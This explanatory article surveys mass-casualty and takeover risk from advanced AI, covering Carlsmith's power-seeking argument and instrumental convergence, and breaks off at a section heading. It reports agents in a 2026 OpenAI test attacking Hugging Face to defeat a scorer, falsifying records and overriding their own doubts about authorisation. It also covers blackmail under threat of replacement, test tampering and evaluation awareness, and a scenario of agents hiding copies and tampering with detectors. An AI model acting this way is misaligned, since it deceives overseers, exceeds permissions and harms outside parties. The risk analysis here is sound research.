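# Mass-casualty risk from advanced AI and the conditions for living with superintelligence without war

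## The question and the outcomes it covers

Mass-casualty risk from advanced AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence, once it is far more capable than people, will lead to the deaths of millions of people or of everyone. Computer scientists, philosophers and scholars of international relations have debated this risk since the early decades of computing, and the heads of several leading AI companies now acknowledge it in public. A second question is on what terms people and such systems could share a planet without large-scale violence, if the systems arrive and people survive.

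Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over facts that nobody has yet, but some of it arises because people use the same term for different outcomes. "AI catastrophe" can mean human extinction, a war between states, or a comfortable world in which people no longer decide anything. An argument that one of these is likely may not apply to the others.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable people, where cognitive work is roughly anything a person could do through a computer, such as writing software or planning a supply line. Where to set the bar is partly a matter of taste, and people who set it differently reach different conclusions about much the same systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets it at the level of the most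 competent humans, which is much harder to reach. The paper also reports that many people expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes neither view. She told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that today's systems come nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

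Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. It can be one machine or many. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, gave CBS News the example of a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit at the pessimistic end of this debate, gives several reasons in *The Problem* (2024) to expect AI to go past the human level rather than settle near it. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Giving an AI ten times the computing power can be a matter of connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. The program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. The hardware points are hard to dispute. The Go example is weaker evidence than it seems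 because, unlike a war or a drug trial, a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can learn by playing itself any number of times.

No superintelligence exists, and the systems that do exist in late 2026 are hard to summarise because their abilities are so uneven. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The model reached the "critical" level of cyber risk and, for the first time in a public OpenAI system, the "high" level for speeding up the development of further AI (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). Three days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, with the help of the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the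 proof by machine within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded that superintelligence is arriving and that models still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). The writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence the other way. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that on real research work AI manages far shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Wang and Naam may well be describing the same shortfall, but they disagree about how long it will last.

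The political scientist James Fearon raises a more basic objection, asking how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable, since viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. A more direct reply is that superintelligence is defined by its results, and people can sometimes recognise a result without following how a machine reached it. Alpöge's proof runs to some 17 million lines of code, which the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls too much for any human to digest, yet a small checking program can confirm that every step follows. But few tasks come with such a checker. There is none for an economic plan or a treaty, so people might struggle to tell a brilliant one from a ruinous one.

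### Misalignment, and why it needs no malice

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. It can arise because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it directly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward behaviour that looks right, and training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, the reward only approximates what people want, so a coding agent rewarded whenever its tests pass may learn to tamper with the tests. Second, rewarding a behaviour does not determine the system's reason for it. One assistant might be honest because honesty helps the user, and another because it has detected signs that someone is checking. The two would behave identically in training but differently afterwards. The concern is practical because frontier systems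 can frequently tell when they are being tested, and because in 2026 agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face.

This account does not require AI systems to be conscious. A system can follow a long and devious strategy without having subjective experiences. AlphaGo Zero beat its opponents, though few people suppose it felt anything about winning. Whether AI systems have experiences matters a great deal for what people would owe them, but much less for how dangerous they would be.

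An AI system could also cause mass casualties without being hostile. The main concern is that it would harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need, since nearly any large project takes land, energy and materials. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill, with no ill will towards ants.

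It is uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones. Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at moral truths and so restrain itself. Others doubt that minds converge in this way, and even a system that recognised the moral truth might not act on it. If the indifference account is right, people could not placate the system, because it would have no grievance against them. They could still give it an incentive to leave them alone or make it unable to interfere with them.

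### From Good's machine to the statement of 2023

The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) collected in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this could happen. He told an audience at IBM that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

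Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), came six years later. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

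Collections of quotations sometimes omit that proviso, although most of the later literature is about it. Good was not a pessimist, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. No one did, which is a reason to be careful about predicting dates. Another weakness is that his argument needs each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If the difficulty of further progress rises faster than the machines' ability, progress levels off, and nothing in Good's definition rules that out.

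Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book-length treatment of Good's proviso, which Bostrom calls the control problem. In his best-known comparison, humans facing a superintelligence are like gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. Humans have one advantage over gorillas because they get to build the superintelligence. But Bostrom thought they would probably get only one try, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its goals.

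By 2023 newspapers were covering the argument. In March, Elon Musk and many others signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). A Los Angeles Times headline, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), also raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is reasonable for executives who sell AI but less plausible for the emeritus professors who signed.

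The sentence contains no mechanism, date or probability, which presumably made it easier to sign. It also names only extinction.

### Four outcomes that come apart

An AI takeover is misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power from humans by means other than payment or trade that they honour. "Misaligned" excludes a president or chief executive who rules through obedient AI. That would be a human seizure of power, which is also a serious danger. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned, in a post quoted by CBS News, that companies that managed to control superintelligence would create the most intense concentration of power in history. "Effectively all" excludes an AI system that holds only one data centre or one province. The last clause excludes AI systems that grow rich by selling useful work and keep their contracts.

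A mass-casualty event is an event or process that kills millions of people or more, whether or not humanity survives. Extinction is the end of the human species. Disempowerment is humans losing the ability to decide their collective future, with or without deaths. Many writers use "existential catastrophe" to mean either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

A takeover involves disempowerment almost by definition. Extinction does too, but only trivially, because nobody remains to decide anything. Almost no other inference from one outcome to another is valid. Extinction does not strictly require a mass-casualty event, since a population that stopped having children would die out without anyone being killed. Four imaginary cases show how far the outcomes can occur independently.

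| Case | Takeover | Mass-casualty event | Extinction | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover in which nobody dies | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A failed takeover that kills millions | No | Yes | No | No |
| A nuclear war over AI that no AI system sought | No | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| A peaceful century after which humans decide nothing | No | No | No | Yes |

A superintelligent system might not have to fight for power. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could spread copies of itself through the internet, hack into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or persuade people to leave it switched on. If a system took control this way within a week and kept everyone fed, whether that was an existential catastrophe would depend on what it did next and on whether people could ever regain control. People also disagree about whether such domination would be bad in principle.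 Morgan Luck, in an article that Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Even if a takeover killed no one in its first year, the system might take the farmland people depend on decades later, so any estimate of the deaths from a takeover needs to specify a time span.

The failed takeover is a thought experiment with no precedent. A misaligned system, well short of superintelligence, is about to be replaced by its developers. It releases a pathogen and disables water supplies, hoping to escape in the confusion. Governments cut the power to its data centres four months later, after eight million people have died. Humans are as much in control as before, so a forecast of the chance of "AI takeover" would not count this disaster. Rendall and colleagues argue that because people could stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent,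 both sides might have reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. If so, a moderately capable AI may be more likely to cause such a disaster than a very strong one, which could safely wait or would simply win.

In the nuclear war case, states fight over AI, and every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its owners ask. One government fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage through superintelligence, and a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, gets out of hand. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. This case has the same entries in the table as the failed takeover, except for some doubt about extinction. Sorting by outcome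 therefore doesn't show that the two cases have different causes and remedies, even though they may kill equally many people. Better alignment could prevent the failed takeover, but it would do little to prevent the war and might even make it more likely, because it would make the rival's AI more useful to the rival.

In the peaceful century, people hand over one decision after another because AI decides better, and nobody seizes anything. The literature calls this gradual disempowerment, and it worries even some people who are keen to build AI. OpenAI concedes in *People must remain in control of the future* that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future. The commentator Zvi reported in *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December 2026, that many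 people shared his opposition to handing the future to AI, and that many also saw how strong the pressure to do so would be.

Disempowerment is defined as a loss of ability, so a country that lets AI run its railways has only delegated the work if it could still take them back by a vote. It loses that ability once nobody understands the railways well enough to run them, or once a vote would change nothing. People living through this might find it hard to say when it happened, because nobody tests whether a vote would still work while the railways are running well.

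### What sharing the planet asks

The second question, about living with superintelligence, is mainly about who controls force, resources and the rules. Force includes armies, police and the power to switch an AI system off. A superintelligence would have a strong incentive to remove that power, since being switched off would thwart almost any aim. Resources are energy, land, chips and money. In Hawking's analogy, ants lose their home to a hydroelectric project simply because people control the land, though nobody wished to fight them.

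The rules are the laws and the procedure for changing them, and they include any limit on how capable AI may become. OpenAI proposes limits that are set relative to human abilities and loosened as confidence in safety grows. It says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but some researchers fear that in practice a few companies would decide.

Bostrom's gorillas control none of the three. They live in the forest people have left them, under conservation laws they had no say in, and some populations do reasonably well. They coexist with humans without war, but only for as long as human goodwill lasts. Most people who hope to live alongside superintelligence want better terms, with humans keeping at least some of the control.

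It is not obvious which part would be enough. Force seems the most basic, because whoever holds it can rewrite property and law. But people who formally command an army may not control it if AI systems design, aim and repair its weapons, and owning the power stations means little to people who cannot defend them or get a court to enforce their title. Avoiding war would also require both sides to prefer the arrangement to fighting, and to keep preferring it while one of them grows more capable every year.

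## The argument that superintelligent AI would seek power over people

Most writers who fear superintelligence make some version of the argument that a very capable AI system with the wrong goals would find power over people useful and be good at getting it, and that people could not take it back. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides this argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so that readers who disagree can say where. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

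Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and their understanding of what power over people would let them do is accurate enough to plan with. An APS system may be poor at many other things, so it need not be a superintelligence.

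Each percentage in the table is his guess for a world in which all the premises above it already hold.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
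| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about a 5% chance that all six claims hold. Carlsmith made that estimate in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Both totals are now mainly of historical interest, and neither was robust. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the original 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2%.

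Another criticism of the method is that a long chain of premises tends to yield a small number, because people hesitate to put any single step near 100%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. The review compares this to a complaint by Nate Soares of MIRI that the risk is more like a set of alternative routes to disaster than a chain. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that failing to break an argument into steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He accepts that catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false, which makes his total a lower bound. A commenter there pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster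 will happen before 2070, which seemed very high to the commenter. Asking people how likely disaster is and how likely they are to avoid it should give consistent answers, and inconsistent ones suggest that their estimate wasn't firm.

### Whether anyone will build such systems

In 2021, the claim that it would be possible to build an APS system was a forecast. By late 2026 it looks much closer to settled, now that OpenAI has released a model that it rates as a critical cyber risk. Setting the first two premises to 100% and changing nothing else gives a total of about 10%. But the estimate for alignment should probably change too. Carlsmith gave alignment decent odds partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on it, and if the systems are already arriving, most of that time is gone.

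The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the further step from capable systems to superintelligence. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and one slow stage, such as making chips, can hold up all the others. Rendall and colleagues, who take a fast explosion seriously, list this paper among what may be the strongest pieces against the idea. They answer that coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, so the feedback loop has arguably begun. This is evidence that AI speeds up its own development, but not that each round of improvement will make the next one faster, which is what Thorstad doubts.

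Thorstad's argument, if correct, undermines I. J. Good's and much of MIRI's. MIRI relies on cases such as Go, where AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Carlsmith's argument would still stand, because it does not depend on machines rapidly redesigning themselves. Slow progress would still help people a great deal by giving them more time to notice and correct failures in weaker systems.

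Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different doubt, about deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly and a firm has to show that a system is reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. They argue that people would meanwhile keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access, which do not depend on solving alignment.

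This is persuasive about hospitals and banks, but less so about AI companies, which use their newest models in their own research before any customer sees them. The worst incident so far, at OpenAI in July 2026, mainly involved a model the company never meant to release. Carlsmith also expects less responsible developers to deploy risky systems first, and the others to come under pressure to follow.

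### Why training may instil the wrong goals

The premise about alignment concerns the relative difficulty of building two kinds of AI system. The first will not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets. The second would do so in some of those situations but looks good enough to use. The second is easier to build whenever testing fails to reveal the difference, which may happen when two systems behave alike for different reasons.

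Carlsmith gave the premise a 40% probability, so he thought it more likely false than true. Training can select strongly against any power-seeking that developers can see, and that alone might help a lot. Ordinary tests should catch many problems, and companies have reasons to fear lawsuits and public anger. But a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is. To succeed, it would have to care about what happens after the test, expect to gain from deployment, and escape detection. Even without deception, managers may deploy a very profitable system because they overestimate how well they can control it.

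Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares think failure is close to certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but people came to want the sweetness that used to go together with energy, and they now buy sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, an AI system might come to want something that went together with human approval during training, and pursue it in a form that has nothing to do with people once it has other options. MIRI states that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding.

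That claim assumes someone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods, so it should be compared with the product of Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5, which is about 10%, rather than with his 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put all three premises near 100%. They and Carlsmith differ partly because they read the evolution analogy differently. Carlsmith calls such comparisons sobering but notes that nobody steered human evolution, whereas developers can inspect AI systems, retrain them and limit what they can reach. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, so the first system strong enough to do so would be a new case, and developers would not get to try again.

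The analogy shows that selection for one thing can produce a desire for another. I don't think it supports a probability near 100%, since people can also care about something quite close to what they were raised to care about. A related argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has a similar weakness. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a fault for a hundred years or more. He may be right that nobody can guarantee safety, but the same is true of many things people live with, and it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

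*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) gives a quite different explanation of bad behaviour. In earlier laboratory tests, models threatened with replacement had resorted to blackmail, which Sornette and colleagues think people misread as a sign of malign intent. Language models learn from the written record of human dealings, which includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps along with a great deal of kindness. On this account, a model in a desperate position with leverage over someone does what people in that position have often done, and it needs no alien goal or drive for power to do so. This is still not reassuring, because Sornette and colleagues expect safety training to suppress such patterns only in some conditions, and to be least reliable under pressure, when the stakes are highest.

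### Why almost any goal would favour power

A misaligned system doesn't necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that is supposed to supply two towns but supplies only one in certain storms. People might die, but the system is not trying to stop anyone from fixing it. It would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

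Instrumental convergence connects the two cases. It is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same few means, because those means serve almost any goal. Nick Bostrom, building on work by Steve Omohundro, listed five: survival, keeping the same goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The first two let an agent keep working towards its goal, and the other three raise its chance of success. On this hypothesis, an agent would seek survival and resources even if nobody had built in a fear of death or a love of money.

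Simple arithmetic shows why being switched off is bad for most goals. Suppose an agent can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, the top-ranked outcome is among those nine in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a formal argument of this kind in 2019. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the ranking is random. Training doesn't pick goals at random, and developers are trying hard to produce the unusual ones that favour accepting shutdown.

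Resource-seeking has appeared even in simple simulations. OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders had no use for the ramps, but they learned to take them and lock them away because the seekers could use them to climb over walls. It is unclear how much planning the agents did, and OpenAI was not trying to discourage this behavior.

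Some object that many intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People are also restrained by laws, moral scruples and rivals of roughly equal strength, and a superintelligence might have none of these restraints. Others object that humans crave power because evolution selected for it. That is probably true of many humans, but instrumental convergence is about what would be useful to a planner, whether or not it evolved.

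Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as empirical and describes how it could turn out false. Training might produce systems that plan well but never consider plans that involve gaining power, much as most people never seriously consider murder. He suspects this would be hard to achieve, because such a system would understand the world well enough to see that power would help it, and would have to ignore that fact every time.

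### What AI agents did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents (models that use tools to act over many steps) isolated from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed the attack. The three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI found out about the attack roughly a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI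 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs in the preceding weeks.

The agents were trying to pass an exam, parts of which may have been impossible. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the problems discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked out within hours how to generate an answer to any problem, then spent days trying to get past an automatic scorer. The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers that came from cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the effort was wasted because OpenAI's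 version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to fool.

This is the best evidence so far for instrumental convergence outside toy environments. Agents with many different problems to solve came to seek the same things: access, credentials and information. OpenAI says some of them stopped reasoning about their own problem and gathered whatever might help the group. But the agents had been assigned to hack, so seeking access was partly just their task. They also showed no sign of wanting to control people. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst cases the investigators found was malicious code with a misleading description. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but all of these seemed to be small and fairly obvious trials.

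The agents' comments about permission are harder to explain innocently. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and carried on. One hesitated, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. During a run that contributed to the main model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test environment became more common, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased, which OpenAI thinks began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams. This is close to what pessimists had predicted, because rewarding success also strengthened cheating. So far, this explanation rests only on OpenAI's own analysis. METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances,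 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's inquiry with Redwood covered only about a week of activity, gave OpenAI a right to redact, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although the investigators say such agents are often unreliable.

A smaller incident followed from 25 to 28 July. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran simulated hacking exercises 122 times and found that in 10 of the runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions all failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. Scientific American highlighted the institute report's mention of "signs of novel, potentially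 deceptive behaviours". The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it. Unclear instructions may explain some of what happened, but a human contractor with the same instructions would probably have known not to attack strangers.

Nobody lost control for long in either incident, and the damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. But the incidents do make part of that premise more plausible. In 2021 it was unclear whether AI agents would knowingly exceed what people had authorised, on a large scale and without any human asking them to. Some have now done so, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products.

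### Whether developers can reduce the failures

OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that in realistic office settings the model was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

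A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, compares these figures with the results of staged temptations. In a trap based on the exam from the July incident, misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. Obedience to rogue instructions on a message board fell from 52% to zero. In realistic work the improvement was only two- or threefold, and milder flags were about as common as before. The post concludes that OpenAI eliminated the failures it knew about without addressing the underlying problem, and that the pattern is difficult to explain in any other way. That last claim seems too strong, because training that genuinely improved a model would probably also help most in the situations closest to the training. But the post is right that a perfect score on a test modelled on a past incident is weak evidence that the model would behave well in a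 new situation.

The post also cites UK AISI's tests of Astra, in which the model carried out malicious actions in simulated environments, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software. These results reflect ability as well as willingness, because a more capable model completes more of what it attempts.

Testers have trouble separating what a model can do from whether it will misbehave when it has the chance, and UK AISI describes the second as a significantly harder scientific problem. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of staged tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of an aim that people did not intend), handles them separately. It tests when agents scheme of their own accord, and then whether they succeed at it when someone guides them. It also checks whether scheming in an agent's written reasoning leads to action, and whether the action can occur without the reasoning. The last check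 matters because companies rely heavily on reading what models write as they think. The agents tested include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the models in the summer incidents, and another AI model simulates their tools.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It confirmed no sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models frequently refused to do the work. Any such result is less reassuring if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* listed this ability among the things that would still have to become true for the argument to hold. Today's leading models often have it, and OpenAI names it as a limitation of the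 Astra results.

A superintelligence with an unintended goal would know that misbehaving in a test would lead to retraining, so it would behave as well as one with good goals. Passing the test would therefore give developers almost no evidence of which kind they had built. A failed test is more informative, because a well-aligned system has no obvious reason to fake a failure. But failures in present systems mainly show that current training leaves unwanted tendencies, not that those tendencies would grow into long-term aims in a more capable system. As far as anyone can tell, the July agents aimed to get a score and to help one another get it, and neither aim extended far beyond the exam.

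### From seeking power to holding it

An AI system that seeks power may fail to get much of it. According to Carlsmith, it would need computing power, money, the cooperation of people or robots, and enough secrecy to acquire all this before anyone intervenes. A system could be better than the best individual hacker and still be weaker than a government with its own AI. People also react to accidents. After several nuclear plant accidents, countries such as the United States built much less nuclear power than they might have. Carlsmith expects increasingly severe failures that people mostly contain, particularly if capabilities grow gradually, but he puts the probability that containment fails permanently at 40%.

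Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, is more optimistic. He argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, that breakthroughs in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that everyone will have an assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract this reasoning, and that of many others, from interviews on a podcast. It compares LeCun's argument with Yampolskiy's and finds that the two men agree on the current state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how quickly AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

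LeCun's defence works only if the defending systems keep working for their owners. The July incident is a bad sign because agents that were supposed to work alone pooled their efforts, and some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn something. But nearly all of them ran on one model from one company, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether systems from rival companies would cooperate against people.

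In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes how a takeover could begin inside an AI company. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, though this percentage is an impression rather than a measurement. In her scenario, agents keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company, tamper with the systems meant to detect them, and recruit newer models. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control the development of future AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on AI. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027. One commenter doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description of a system trying very hard to finish its task,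 and another asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the machines. The scenario also depends on every later step going undetected, and Cotra acknowledges that the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide.

Such scenarios skip a step, because more power for AI does not automatically mean less for people. The philosopher Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) asks what else would have to be true for one to lead to the other. Instrumental convergence shows that some additional power is useful for most goals, but a takeover also requires that the system either want so much power that a modest share will not do or regard people as a threat to the share it has. A system that only aims to prove theorems might be satisfied with a few data centres if it were confident that nobody would switch them off. The usual reply is that it could never be fully confident while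 people were able to do so, and that more computers would always prove more theorems. The first half of the reply depends partly on what people do, because they could choose to make the system's position more secure.

A system facing rivals of similar strength, human or artificial, may also do better by accepting a compromise, because it could lose everything if it tried to seize control and failed. Carlsmith considers cases in which people share power with misaligned systems that they can no longer dislodge. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts that the arrangement would last, since a system with long-term goals would keep trying to increase its share. He also warns against relying on an AI's strategic reasons for restraint once it is much more powerful than people. Compromise is therefore most plausible while the two sides are roughly matched, and superintelligence,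 by definition, would leave people badly outmatched unless they had comparable systems on their side.

Carlsmith was most confident in the last premise, that permanent and unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and gave it a probability of 95%. This estimate concerns the loss of humanity's future, so it would apply even to a takeover that killed nobody. He doubts that greater intelligence would by itself lead a system to better goals. A program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to relieve poverty, as it became more intelligent. He allows that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, provided people choose it knowingly.

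## Whether an AI takeover would kill most people

Carlsmith's argument ends with nearly all of humanity out of power but leaves open how many people would survive. Writers who agree that a takeover would be a disaster disagree about this, and their estimates of the death toll run from about half of all people to practically everyone. The question is hypothetical for now, since today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

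Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives the most explicit estimate. Assuming that misaligned AI systems have taken over, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and the expected share of people who die at about 50%. The expected share is an average weighted by probability, so it would be 50% if half of humanity were certain to die, and also if there were an even chance of everyone dying or no one. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

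He defines death broadly enough to include rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI, because that would turn people into someone else without their informed consent. Uploading people (scanning their brains and running the scans as software) would also count if they would still object after thinking it over. Extinction means that a takeover kills every human, in this sense, within 300 years.

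### Three causes of death

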